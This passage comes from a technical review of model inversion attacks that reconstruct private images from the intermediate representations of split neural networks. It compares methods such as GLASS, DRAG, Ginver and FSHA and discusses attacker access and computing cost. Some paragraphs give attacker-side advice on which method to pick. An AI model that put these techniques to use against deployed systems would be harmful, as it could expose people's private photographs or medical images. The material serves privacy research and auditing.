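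The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 cut at three depths, on 64 by 64 pixel CelebA faces. The first number in each cell is PSNR in decibels and the second is LPIPS.

| Method | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with total variation | 24.1 / 0.27 | 21.3 / 0.41 | 14.1 / 0.64 |
| Deep image prior | 28.9 / 0.12 | 24.0 / 0.28 | 19.1 / 0.51 |
| Inverse network | 25.1 / 0.24 | 23.0 / 0.28 | 20.8 / 0.29 |
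| GLASS | 29.3 / 0.09 | 25.5 / 0.15 | 20.3 / 0.24 |
| PFO | 33.1 / 0.05 | 27.4 / 0.12 | 21.8 / 0.22 |

PFO performs best at every cut, and its lead is largest at the shallow one. The inverse network's performance drops the least with depth. At the deep cut, it has a higher PSNR than GLASS but a worse LPIPS.

Qiu and colleagues then removed parts of PFO to see what each contributes. At the shallow cut, block-by-block search without the l1 ball raised PSNR from 28.3 to 32.2 dB, and adding the ball raised it to 33.1 dB. At the middle cut, block-by-block search without the ball did not improve PSNR (24.4 dB, against 24.5 dB without the search) and made LPIPS worse, but adding the ball raised PSNR to 27.4 dB. Unlike the shallow representation, the deeper one holds too little detail to guide the block-by-block search without the ball.

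The stripped-down version of PFO without block-by-block search closely resembles GLASS but scored 1 to 2 dB lower at all three cuts. Small differences in how the early stages run therefore affect the results by about as much as PFO's lead over GLASS at the middle and deep cuts. PFO was also far from accurate on a large convolutional version of CLIP, with a PSNR of 15 to 17 dB on faces of 256 by 256 pixels.

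### Searching the input of a diffusion model

A StyleGAN works best on one kind of picture. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion cover a much wider range, so several attacks use them instead.

*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a whole diffusion model as the generator G and searches over the random noise that the model starts from. At each of 1,500 steps, the model turns the noise into an image over 20 denoising steps, the client part computes the image's representation, and the gradient passes back through the client part and all the denoising steps. Before every run, Zhang and colleagues rescale the starting noise to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the model is designed to start from such noise. They report that this greatly improved the results.

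Their model also accepts text, which lets an attacker add what they already know about a particular image. They tested this on ResNet-50 features from layer 48, using prompts such as "blue sky" and "snow" for pictures with simple backgrounds. SSIM rose from 0.03 to 0.54. But a prompt describing a yellow pickup truck did not help with a picture of one, probably because the model generated a truck of the wrong shape in the wrong place.

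The similarity between consecutive video frames provides a further prior. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed four frames, taken half a second apart, in one search that kept their starting noise similar. This raised SSIM by an average of 0.39 over ten clips.

### DRAG

Lei and colleagues' DRAG uses a diffusion model differently. Instead of generating a complete image thousands of times, it generates one and corrects its course along the way. It works on the compressed codes of Stable Diffusion 1.5, starting from pure noise and passing through 250 noise levels. At each level it repeats these steps 16 times:

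1. **Estimate the clean image.** The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current code, and DRAG subtracts it and decodes the result.
2. **Find the guidance gradient.** DRAG runs the estimated image through the client part, measures the distance from h, and calculates how to change the noisy code to reduce it. A weak penalty keeps pixel values in range.
3. **Smooth the gradient.** It limits the gradient's size and passes it through Adam, whose stored averages carry over between repetitions and noise levels.
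4. **Denoise with guidance.** Each denoising step normally adds a little fresh random noise. DRAG mixes the smoothed gradient into that noise and rescales the mixture to the length that the noise would normally have.
5. **Add noise again.** It returns the code to the previous noise level and repeats.

The first step uses a simple formula. If zₜ is the noisy code, ε is the predicted noise and α is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at this noise level, the estimate is

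ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − α) · ε) / √α

Suppose one number in the clean code is 2, the noise is 0.5 and α is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If the model predicts the noise correctly, the estimate of the clean value is (1.9 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 2. If it predicts 0.3 instead, the estimate is 2.15. DRAG needs to estimate the clean code because the client part learned from clean images and gives unreliable results on noisy ones.

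Rescaling in the fourth step keeps the code at the noise level the diffusion model requires. The gradient's default share of the mixture is 0.2. A larger share makes the image match h more closely but can make it less realistic, while too small a share makes the attack fail. Repeated noising lets DRAG correct the image many times at each level, since one gradient step is rarely enough when the client part is non-convex. Lei and colleagues found that Adam improved the results considerably, especially at deep layers.

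### How these searches compare as the cut deepens

Lei and colleagues ran their tests on ten images each from ImageNet, MSCOCO (everyday scenes) and FFHQ (faces). GLASS used a StyleGAN trained on faces for the FFHQ images and one trained on ImageNet for the others, while DRAG used the same Stable Diffusion model for all of them. The table gives MS-SSIM and then LPIPS for the CLIP vision transformer.

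| Cut after layer | Deep image prior | GLASS | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.87 / 0.15 | 0.96 / 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.06 | 0.95 / 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.86 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.80 / 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.19 |

At layers 0 and 3, the untrained generator beats DRAG on both measures and on a third that compares the images' representations in another network. The same happens at shallow cuts in DINOv2 and in the convolutional CLIP. DRAG's LPIPS barely changes between layers 0 and 6, which suggests that something other than the representation limits it there. The limit is probably Stable Diffusion's compressed code, which represents a 224 by 224 image with 3,136 numbers, 48 times fewer than its pixel values. When h already determines the fine detail, a generator that cannot reproduce all of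 that detail limits the reconstruction.

The ranking of the methods changes from layer 6 on, and by layer 12 only DRAG gives a recognisable image. DRAG does even better on the last layer of DINOv2, with an MS-SSIM of 0.76 and an LPIPS of 0.14. It does worse on the last block of the convolutional CLIP, with an MS-SSIM of 0.52 and an LPIPS of 0.22, but still beats the other methods.

GLASS does poorly here partly because most of the images are not faces. Lei and colleagues found that GLASS did about as well as DRAG on faces but produced visible artefacts on ImageNet pictures at deep cuts, even though its generator was trained on ImageNet. That generator also takes an object category as input, so the search had to find a mixture of its 1,000 categories as well as a latent code. With 30 test images, the small differences in the table mean little, but the gap at layers 9 and 12 is too large to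 be chance.

### Why the starting point matters

A search inside a generator can still get stuck, because the generator does not make the objective convex. Suppose the client part computes f(x) = x³ − 3x and the attacker sees 18. Only x = 3 gives that value, so the output determines the input. But a search that takes small steps from 0 moves left and stops at −1, where f(x) is 2 and a small step either way would lower it. Every start below 1 ends there, and every start above 1 ends at 3.

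The search's result depends on where it starts, and an inverse network can provide a better starting point. If the network estimates 2.5, the search begins on the correct side of 1 and moves to exactly 3, removing the network's error.

GAN inversion has combined trained encoders with optimisation for years. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) describes early work that trained an encoder to predict a photograph's latent code and then refined the code by optimisation. According to *UnGANable* (2022), a study of defences against face manipulation, the encoder helps because the objective is so non-convex that the quality of the result depends strongly on the initial code. Some systems also use the refined code as a training target for the encoder, including one described in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022). *Image Inversion* (2025) reports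 that the field is moving towards hybrid methods.

### GLASS++ and DRAG++

GLASS++ applies the idea to split inference. Li and colleagues noticed that GLASS got stuck at deep cuts, where the representation has little information about where things are in the image. They replaced the Z search with an encoder that maps the representation directly to a W+ code. One module turns the representation into the shape of an image, and two more, borrowed from a GAN inversion system, turn the result into the ten copies of w. The W+ search starts from this code.

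With a cut after the third block, GLASS++ had an SSIM of 0.833, compared with 0.685 for an inverse network alone. Its LPIPS was 0.128, only slightly better than GLASS's 0.140. At that depth, most of the improvement over older methods comes from StyleGAN and the search, and the encoder adds little.

DRAG++ starts from the image produced by Lei and colleagues' inverse network, adds enough noise to bring it to 30 per cent of the way up the noise schedule, and runs DRAG from there. The noise hides the blurred fine detail but leaves the layout and colours mostly intact, so the diffusion model can redraw the texture guided by h. The table gives MS-SSIM, LPIPS and DINO similarity for the CLIP vision transformer. DINO similarity measures how alike the two images are according to a separate image encoder, and higher values are better.

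| Cut after layer | Inverse network | DRAG | DRAG++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 / 0.011 / 0.994 | 0.959 / 0.049 / 0.926 | 0.961 / 0.049 / 0.923 |
| 3 | 0.976 / 0.035 / 0.946 | 0.950 / 0.037 / 0.972 | 0.950 / 0.035 / 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.912 / 0.180 / 0.787 | 0.903 / 0.047 / 0.978 | 0.909 / 0.046 / 0.979 |
| 9 | 0.819 / 0.299 / 0.713 | 0.797 / 0.097 / 0.965 | 0.822 / 0.088 / 0.970 |
| 12 | 0.744 / 0.362 / 0.666 | 0.674 / 0.186 / 0.933 | 0.726 / 0.169 / 0.949 |

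At layer 0 the inverse network scores best on all three measures, so an attacker gains nothing there by using a diffusion model. At layer 12 it still has the best MS-SSIM, but its LPIPS is about twice that of the other two methods, another example of the perception-distortion trade-off.

The better starting point makes almost no difference to DRAG up to layer 6. At layer 12 it closes most of the gap in MS-SSIM between DRAG and the inverse network, and slightly improves LPIPS. DRAG probably depends less on its starting point than GLASS does, because it begins at high noise levels, where only the rough layout is determined, and adds noise again at every level.

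### What "optimisation" and "learning" still mean

The distinction originally also separated hand-written priors from learned ones, but GLASS, PFO and DRAG all search and owe most of their success at deep cuts to a network trained on public images. The labels have also become unreliable. Li and colleagues class GLASS++ as learning-based although it ends with a search. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting attacks into "sample-specific" ones, which start again for each target, and "general" ones, which do not.

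Zhang and colleagues used the same diffusion model with both methods, which helps to separate the effect of the prior from that of the method. They searched for the model's starting noise, and they also trained a network on 4,096 public pairs to predict that noise from the representation. They then tried each method with only the diffusion model's decoder, and with no pretrained part. The table shows SSIM for ResNet-50 cut after layer 36.

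| Pretrained part | Search for each target | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Decoder only | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Whole diffusion model | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Adding the diffusion model raises SSIM by at least 0.6 with either method. Using a search instead of a trained network raises it by at most 0.21 with the diffusion model and by 0.27 with the decoder. The comparison between columns is approximate because the search ran on 100 images and the network on 1,024. The comparison between rows may also overstate the value of pretraining. Perera and colleagues retrained two of the networks, one with no pretrained part and one with the decoder, on 68,410 images and five other target models. Both had an average PSNR of 20.5 dB and nearly equal LPIPS. A network trained on only 4,096 pairs has more to gain from a pretrained decoder.

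It is more useful to ask what an attack learned beforehand, and whether it compares its candidate image with h.

| Attack | Learned from images alone | Learned from pairs | Compares candidate with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, deep image prior | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| GLASS, PFO, DRAG | Generator | Nothing | Yes |
| Plain inverse network | Nothing | Inverse network | No |
| FIA-Flow | Generator | Alignment and correction | No |
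| GLASS++, DRAG++ | Generator | Encoder or inverse network | Yes |

A generator trained only on images is not tied to any particular client part, whereas an inverse network trained on pairs fits only the client part and cut layer that produced them. Lei and colleagues used one copy of Stable Diffusion, without retraining it, against three encoders at five depths each. The generator still depends on its training images. When Lei and colleagues swapped in a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, DRAG's LPIPS at layer 12 rose from 0.19 to 0.49.

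Comparing the candidate's representation with h lets an attack correct its errors on each target, but it requires a new search every time. GLASS++ and DRAG++ combine the strengths of both methods, but also their requirements, so the attacker needs the client part's weights, a set of public pairs and a generator that can produce the kind of image being recovered.

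## What the attacker must know about the model and the data

Attacks on split inference rest on three separate assumptions: that the attacker can read the client part's weights, can run chosen inputs through it, and has public data resembling the private data. GLASS++ and DRAG++ need the client part's weights, public inputs paired with their intermediate representations, and a trained generator, and a real attacker will often lack at least one of these.

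Access to the weights includes query access, because the attacker can run a copy of the client part as often as they like. An attacker who can only query the client part can use its outputs to train a shadow model.

| Method | Weights | Queries | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with total variation or the deep image prior | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Search inside a trained generator | Needed | Not needed | Images to train the generator, unless a suitable one already exists |
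| Inverse network | Not needed | One per public image | Images like the private ones |
| Inverse network followed by a search | Needed | Not needed | Images like the private ones |
| Search on a shadow model | Not needed | Helpful | Images like the private ones, usually with labels |

If the search uses a generator instead of a hand-written prior, it also requires images to train the generator. This requirement is looser than an inverse network's, because the images do not have to be paired with their representations.

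### The 2019 experiments

He and colleagues tested each level of access on two small networks. Their MNIST digit network has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and they cut it after each convolutional layer. Their CIFAR-10 photograph network has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they cut it after the first, fourth and sixth convolutional layers. In these tests the server ran all the fully connected layers.

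The attacker with the weights searched for the input by optimisation with total variation regularisation. The attacker with query access trained an inverse network on the target network's training images, other images from the same distribution, or random noise. The attacker with neither weights nor query access trained a shadow model and ran the same search on it. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions, with values below 0.3 counted as unrecognisable.

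| Attack | What the attacker has | Digits, layer 1 | Digits, layer 2 | Photos, layer 1 | Photos, layer 4 | Photos, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Weights | 0.997 | 0.600 | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Inverse network | Queries, the target's training images | 0.989 | 0.733 | 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Inverse network | Queries, other images from the same distribution | 0.995 | 0.805 | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
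| Inverse network | Queries, random noise | 0.719 | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Search on a shadow model | Queries | 0.997 | 0.610 | 0.977 | 0.689 | 0.115 |
| Search on a shadow model | Similar images, client part's architecture | 0.912 | 0.465 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Search on a shadow model | Similar images only | 0.695 | 0.323 | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

He and colleagues conclude that the attacker does not need the exact training images, since other images from the same distribution work about as well. That holds for four of the five cuts, but at the deepest cut only the network trained on the exact images scores above 0.3.

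An inverse network trained on random noise was nearly perfect at the first photograph cut. That cut comes before the ReLU, so the client part only multiplies and adds, and it produces 64 numbers at each position from three colour values. An inverse that is correct for noise is then probably correct for photographs too. At the deeper cuts, the inverse network has to fill in missing detail, but neighbouring pixels in the noise it was trained on are unrelated.

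From these results, He and colleagues conclude that an attacker with the weights should use the search if they know nothing about the training data, and otherwise an inverse network, which gives better results for less effort. An attacker who can only query the model should also prefer an inverse network to a shadow model. An attacker with neither weights nor query access can only use a shadow model. He and colleagues advise model owners to keep at least one fully connected layer on the device, to train on data whose distribution the attacker doesn't know, and to restrict queries.

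### Whether the advice still holds

The preference for inverse networks over search came from comparing a network that had a learned prior with a search that had a hand-written one. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues also found that the inverse network beat a search with a total variation prior at every cut. But their own method, which searches inside a generator trained on public faces, beat the inverse network at every cut.

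Lei and colleagues got a more mixed result at their deepest cut of the CLIP vision transformer, where the inverse network reproduced the layout more accurately but DRAG's picture looked more like the original. An attacker with both weights and public images should therefore still train an inverse network for an accurate layout. For a recognisable picture, the attacker should search inside a generator, ideally starting from the inverse network's output.

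Optimisation still makes sense at shallow cuts when the attacker has no public data. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) explains that shallow representations are richer and the layers before them simpler, so the gradients are easier to follow. At deep cuts, however, the attacker can now train an inverse network without any real images, and this can beat optimisation by a wide margin.

For an attacker with only queries, the advice has lasted well. Perera and colleagues still train on pairs of public images and representations.

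Fully connected layers protect inputs less reliably than the advice about them suggests. He and colleagues cut the digit network after each layer in turn, and reconstructions got much worse at the first fully connected layer, which mixes information from the whole image and usually outputs fewer numbers than it receives. But they ran this test with the shadow model, their weakest attack. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already recovered blurred images with roughly the right colours from AlexNet's fully connected layers. Mixing information across the whole image is also not enough to hide it. Every block of a vision transformer can mix information from all the patches, yet DRAG still recovered recognisable images after the twelfth block.

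### How realistic it is to have the weights

He et al. justified assuming white-box access by pointing to owners who deploy published networks unchanged. Lei et al. argue that this has become more common because many large systems, including assistants that answer questions about pictures, use public vision encoders with frozen weights. If a phone runs the first layers of a public CLIP encoder, anyone can download those layers, and the server's operator can identify the encoder from the later layers it holds.

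The operator may also have the weights of a private network. Li and colleagues point out that the company providing the service typically needs the whole network to divide it.

The assumption fails in the setting split learning was designed for, where the organisation that owns the data also trains the client part and only rents the server. According to *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020), the clients choose the network and the server sees neither the architecture nor the weights of their part. An owner who starts from a public encoder can also fine-tune it or add a private layer on the device. Lei and colleagues' results don't show how much protection this gives, because their attacker had the encoder's exact weights even after fine-tuning.

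White-box attacks are useful even where no outsider could run them, because a defender always has the weights and can use the attack to audit their own system. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* treats the white-box search as such an audit, and separately tests a server with auxiliary data.

An attacker relying on query access must see the representations of the inputs they submit. He et al. say that query access applies when an owner offers predictions to the public, but an ordinary user receives only the prediction. The attacker must therefore be both a user and the server's operator (or someone intercepting the traffic). This is easy with a consumer app, because the operator can install it, feed it public photographs and record the representations that reach the server. It is much harder with a hospital's scanner. A consumer app also puts the client part of the model on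 the attacker's own phone, from which they may be able to extract the weights.

### When the public data differ from the private data

In *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, an extended version of the 2019 study, He, Zhang and Lee argue that an attacker can easily collect similar data, such as faces for a face recogniser or medical records for a diagnostic system. Yin and colleagues, who built Ginver, used the same two fields as examples of data that are hard to get. He, Zhang and Lee are clearly right about faces, since there are several large public collections. Some medical data are also public, such as the two sets of skin photographs that Pasquini and colleagues used in their tests, but many kinds of medical record have no public counterpart.

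Even a mild difference between the public data and the target data can weaken the attack. Li and colleagues attacked CelebA faces with a generator trained on FFHQ, another collection of faces with different alignment and more variety. With the cut after the third block, GLASS++ fell from an SSIM of 0.833 to 0.727 and from a PSNR of 26.6 to 24.0 dB, and LPIPS rose from 0.128 to 0.211. Letting the search also change the generator's weights to fit the target's representation raised SSIM only to 0.736, which recovered less than a tenth of the drop.

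Even with the wrong faces, GLASS++ had a higher SSIM than the plain inverse network in the same study (0.685). But both collections consist of faces, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker who has the wrong kind of picture.

Lei and colleagues tested a larger difference between the inverse network's training data and the target images in two ways. They first attacked aerial photographs using an inverse network trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects and animals from the ground. DRAG and DRAG++ both produced good reconstructions, but the paper shows only pictures, without scores. This test is hard for the inverse network but probably not for Stable Diffusion, whose huge training set is likely to include aerial photographs.

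The second, more informative test used a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms instead of Stable Diffusion to attack the same 30 faces, objects and everyday scenes. The table gives MS-SSIM and then LPIPS for the CLIP vision transformer.

| Cut after layer | DRAG, Stable Diffusion | DRAG, bedrooms only | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.02 |
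| 6 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.60 |

The results support a weaker conclusion than Lei and colleagues draw. They argue that DRAG is robust partly because the bedroom version comes first or second among the searches at most layers. At layers 0 and 3, the representation already determines the image, so the wrong prior does no harm. At layers 6 and 9, a generator trained on the wrong pictures does worse than an untrained one. At layer 12 it does better, but neither gives a good picture.

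An inverse network makes similar errors, and they are easier to see. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* attacks a recogniser of handwritten Japanese characters with inverse networks trained on Japanese characters, on digits, or on a larger set that includes Latin letters. At shallow cuts, all three give accurate reconstructions. Past a certain depth, the network trained on digits turns Japanese characters into shapes like a 0, and the one trained on the larger set produces shapes like a D. The expected pre-image predicts this, since the network averages over its training images when the representation contains little information about the input.

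The larger set gave better reconstructions than the digits overall, but the digits did better when both sets had the same number of examples. More data can therefore partly make up for a worse match. The inverse networks could also overfit, reconstructing the public images well and the private ones badly, so an attacker who checks only the public images may overestimate how well the attack works.

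### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can query the client part but not read its weights can still search for the input by estimating the gradient from the outputs. Suppose again that the client part adds two numbers, the attacker sees 3, and the search is at (0, 0). A query there returns 0, so the squared error is 9. A query at (0.1, 0) returns 0.1, so the squared error is 8.41. The error falls by 0.59 when the first number rises by 0.1, so the estimated slope is −5.9, close to the true slope of −6.

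This takes one extra query for each input number at every step. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so each step would need 12,289 queries. Averaging over random changes, as Ginver does, needs far fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

A generator reduces the search to adjusting its code, which in StyleGAN is usually 512 numbers. Li and colleagues used this in a black-box version of GLASS, with an optimiser that needs no gradients. They report that 2,000 rounds were enough to recover useful information, whereas they allowed 20,000 steps for the gradient search.

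An attacker using gradient-free search has to query the model again for every target, whereas one using an inverse network needs queries only to produce the training pairs. A limit on queries would therefore hinder the search more. Gradient-free search makes most sense for an attacker who has a good generator and wants to recover a few particular images.

### Training an inverse network without real images

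Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, remove the need for public data but keep the need for weights. Their method uses information that many networks store about their training images. A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel of a representation, and to do this it keeps a running average and variance for the channel. The attack has three stages:

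1. Start with random images and adjust them until their averages and variances match the stored ones in every layer. If a layer's record for a channel shows an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.09, the batch of synthetic images has to produce about the same. A penalty on roughness keeps the images looking natural. Dong and colleagues made 10,000 of them.
2. Divide the client part into blocks and train a small inverse network for the first block on the synthetic images.
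3. Train another small inverse network for the next block, and continue to the last. Each one has to undo its own block and also work with the ones before it, since small errors would otherwise grow from block to block.

The training loss for block k adds up three terms, all measured as sums of absolute differences:

L = ‖u − g(F(u))‖ + ‖x − x̂‖ + Σ ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̂)‖

Here F is the block, g is its inverse, u is the block's input and x̂ is the image that the chain of inverses produces from the synthetic image x. The last term compares the representations f_l of x and x̂ at every layer of the client part. The search makes the same comparison, but only at the cut and separately for each target.

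Dong and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with RepVGG-A0, a classifier with 22 convolutional blocks. They trained the inverse networks they compared it with on the same synthetic images.

| Method | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Block-by-block inversion | 18.8 dB | 0.44 |
| He and colleagues' search | 10.9 dB | 1.08 |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox's network with perceptual and adversarial losses | 9.1 dB | 0.73 |

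The advantage is large, but at 18.8 dB a typical pixel is still off by about 11 per cent of the range. The inverse network in the last row was designed for a large set of real photographs and would do better with them, so the table shows only how the methods compare when the attacker has none. With the same method, Dong and colleagues also recovered recognisable images from a ResNet-50 after 42 convolutional layers. After RepVGG's final fully connected layer, they could recover only the main colour.

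The attacker still has a prior here, because the stored averages and variances roughly summarise the private owner's training data. Vision transformers such as CLIP's usually normalise each input separately and store no such summary, so the first stage would need a different source of synthetic images for them.

### Why a shadow model can mislead

The server's operator may have no weights and no queries, but does have the later layers, which we can write as f₂. He and colleagues use these to train the shadow model s on labelled public images:

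s = argmin (1/M) Σ cross-entropy( f₂(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

The cross-entropy penalty grows as the network gives the correct label yᵢ a lower probability. The later layers stay fixed, so training pushes s to produce representations that they can classify. The attacker then runs the ordinary search with s in place of the client part.

A shadow model can predict every label correctly and still compute the wrong representations. Suppose the client part sends two numbers unchanged and the server adds them. A shadow model that swaps the two numbers gives the right answer for every input, so the operator can't notice the mistake. If the private input is (1, 2), the search on this shadow model finds (2, 1), with a representation distance of zero.

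The 2019 results suggest that this ambiguity matters more than a lack of data. The attacker trained a shadow model with the right architecture on the target's own training images, but inputs recovered from the output of the photograph network's fourth layer had an SSIM of only 0.175, compared with 0.694 when the attacker had the real weights. When the attacker could query the target and train the shadow model on the true representations, the SSIM was 0.689.

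Li and colleagues improved results in this setting with a version of GLASS that fine-tunes the model and limits the search to a safer region of the generator's codes. With the cut after the second block, SSIM rose from 0.152 to 0.392, still far below the 0.833 that GLASS++ reached at a deeper cut with access to the weights.

### Attacks during split learning

In split learning, the server receives representations of private images in every round while the client part is being trained, and it usually has the images' labels too. It does not have the client part's weights and cannot choose the inputs, but it can use what it receives to align a shadow model with the client part.

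The feature-space hijacking attack, or FSHA, of Pasquini and colleagues goes further and changes the client part itself. It needs public images from the same domain, but not the architecture or even the task. The server does four things:

1. It trains a small network on public images, together with an inverse network that can undo it.
2. It trains a discriminator to tell this small network's representations from the ones that the client sends.
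3. It sends the client gradients that reward fooling the discriminator, instead of gradients from the real task. The client part gradually learns to produce representations like the small network's.
4. It runs the client's representations through the inverse network.

The attack took about 1,000 rounds on handwritten digits and about 3,000 on celebrity faces. Splitting the network at a deeper layer slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. The attack also tolerated poor public data. Using UTKFace, whose faces vary much more in age and ethnicity, as the public data for attacking CelebA made almost no difference. In the opposite direction, the attack recovered infants and greyscale pictures, which CelebA lacks. Removing one digit from the public set raised the error for that digit only slightly, except for 0. This tolerance contrasts with the bedroom experiment, probably because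 the server makes the client's part of the network keep the information that a prior would otherwise have to supply.

The weakness of FSHA is that the client may notice the attack. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that the loss on the real task falls much more slowly under FSHA. Passive attacks avoid this slowdown by following the protocol. PCAT trains a shadow model and an inverse network alongside the real training, using public images and the server's own layers. Another passive attack, UnSplit, searches for the shadow model and the private input at the same time. It gave unrecognisable images in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which is unsurprising, since many wrong pairs of model and input can match h.

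Zhu and colleagues found that a plain shadow model classified public images about as well as the real network classified private ones, but the inverse network trained on it could not decode the client's representations. Their attack, SDAR, adds one discriminator that pushes the shadow model's representations of public images to look like the client's representations of private ones, and another that pushes the images decoded from the client's representations to look like real photographs.

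On CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer ResNet of which the client ran 15 layers, SDAR reconstructed images with a mean squared error of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a PSNR of about 16.7 dB). This error was 63 per cent lower than PCAT's, and the images looked only slightly worse than FSHA's. Cutting the public set to a twentieth of the size of the private one raised the error to 0.030. On CIFAR-100, leaving 10 of the 100 categories out of the public set raised the error from 0.022 to 0.033.

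Zhu and colleagues also found that networks with more filters per layer are easier to attack, because they send more numbers for each image. PCAT was originally tested on a network with up to 512 filters per layer and at most four convolutional layers on the client, while the ResNet has between 16 and 64 filters per layer. Some of the earlier success of passive attacks therefore came from testing them on networks that were easier to attack.

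The server can also combine the representations with the returned gradients, since both cross the cut. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) notes that attackers have used both, including during the fine-tuning of language models.

Part of SDAR might carry over to split inference. Its discriminator on representations needs only a large number of private representations, which a server also collects after training and which the 2019 shadow model did not use. But the server would no longer have the private labels, and its layers would no longer be training alongside the client's, so SDAR would probably do no better in split inference than it does during training.

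## Computing cost for each target and in advance

A search starts again for every target, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. An inverse network is expensive to train, but each target after that costs very little. For n targets, the totals are

search: n · t_search

inverse network: T_train + M · t_query + n · t_pass

Here t_search is the time for one complete search and T_train is the time to train the inverse network. M is the number of public pairs, t_query is the time to run one public image through the client part, and t_pass is the time the trained network takes to invert one representation. Setting the totals equal gives the break-even number of targets:

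n* = (T_train + M · t_query) / (t_search − t_pass)

The search is cheaper below n* and the inverse network is cheaper above it.

Collecting pairs of inputs and representations to train the inverse network usually adds little computing time. Perera and colleagues used 68,410 pairs, which the client part would process in 23 minutes at 20 milliseconds per image. The black-box version of Ginver needs far more queries, 50 per image at every training step. Yin and colleagues set aside 7,200 CIFAR-10 images for training the inverse network, and a hundred passes through them would take 36 million queries, compared with 7,200 for ordinary pairs.

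### Early timings

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search took about 6 seconds per image on a GPU, while one pass through Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverse network took about 5 milliseconds. The network therefore had to invert about 600 images to make up for each hour of training.

Dosovitskiy and Brox did not report how many hours they trained, but they made at least 15 passes through 1.28 million images. At 5 milliseconds per image, that would take 27 hours, about as long as inverting 16,000 images by optimisation. This is a rough guess, since training also needs a backward pass, which adds time, while batching saves time.

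Yin and colleagues measured how long their trained network and He and colleagues' search each took to recover 100 images on the same computer, which had an RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Cut after | Search, CIFAR-10 | Ginver, CIFAR-10 | Search, faces | Ginver, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation layer | 77 s | 0.46 s | 107 s | 1.02 s |
| Second | 132 s | 0.50 s | 403 s | 1.14 s |
| Fourth | 394 s | 0.52 s | 453 s | 1.36 s |
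| Last | 446 s | 0.68 s | 992 s | 1.37 s |

The search takes six to nine times as long at the deepest cut as at the shallowest, while the trained network's time barely changes in absolute terms. The number of images needed to make up for the training time therefore depends on the cut. On CIFAR-10, an hour of training would be made up after about 4,700 images at the first activation layer and about 810 at the last. Yin and colleagues did not report Ginver's training time, so the actual number can't be calculated from their table. They write in their introduction that existing attacks take minutes per image, but the longest time in the table works out to 10 seconds per image.

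### Better priors make the search slower

Lei and colleagues timed five searches at the deepest cut of three image encoders, on 224 by 224 pixel images. The table shows their times for the CLIP vision transformer. The last two columns give the number of searches that would take as long as training each of two inverse networks, which took 56 and 103 hours.

| Search | Steps | Total time | Time per step | Searches in 56 hours | Searches in 103 hours |
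|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 20,000 | 6 min 42 s | 20 ms | 501 | 922 |
| Deep image prior | 20,000 | 24 min 20 s | 73 ms | 138 | 254 |
| GLASS, face generator | 20,000 | 21 min 28 s | 64 ms | 157 | 288 |
| GLASS, ImageNet generator | 20,000 | 1 h 37 min 8 s | 291 ms | 35 | 64 |
| DRAG | 4,000 | 32 min 52 s | 493 ms | 102 | 188 |

The prior accounts for most of DRAG's computing time. The search with total variation does little more than run the client part forwards and backwards, taking 20 milliseconds per step. A DRAG step also runs Stable Diffusion and its decoder, and takes about 25 times as long. DRAG took almost the same time for all three target encoders, between 32 minutes 40 seconds and 33 minutes 4 seconds.

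Generative priors have made the search much slower since the founding papers. DRAG takes 33 minutes, more than 300 times as long as Mahendran and Vedaldi's 6 seconds, even though GPUs have become much faster. But DRAG recovers recognisable images from cuts where the older searches fail.

Lei and colleagues do not say whether their times are for one image or a batch. They took ten images from each dataset, and if each time covered all ten, every break-even number in the table would be ten times larger.

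### A break-even calculation

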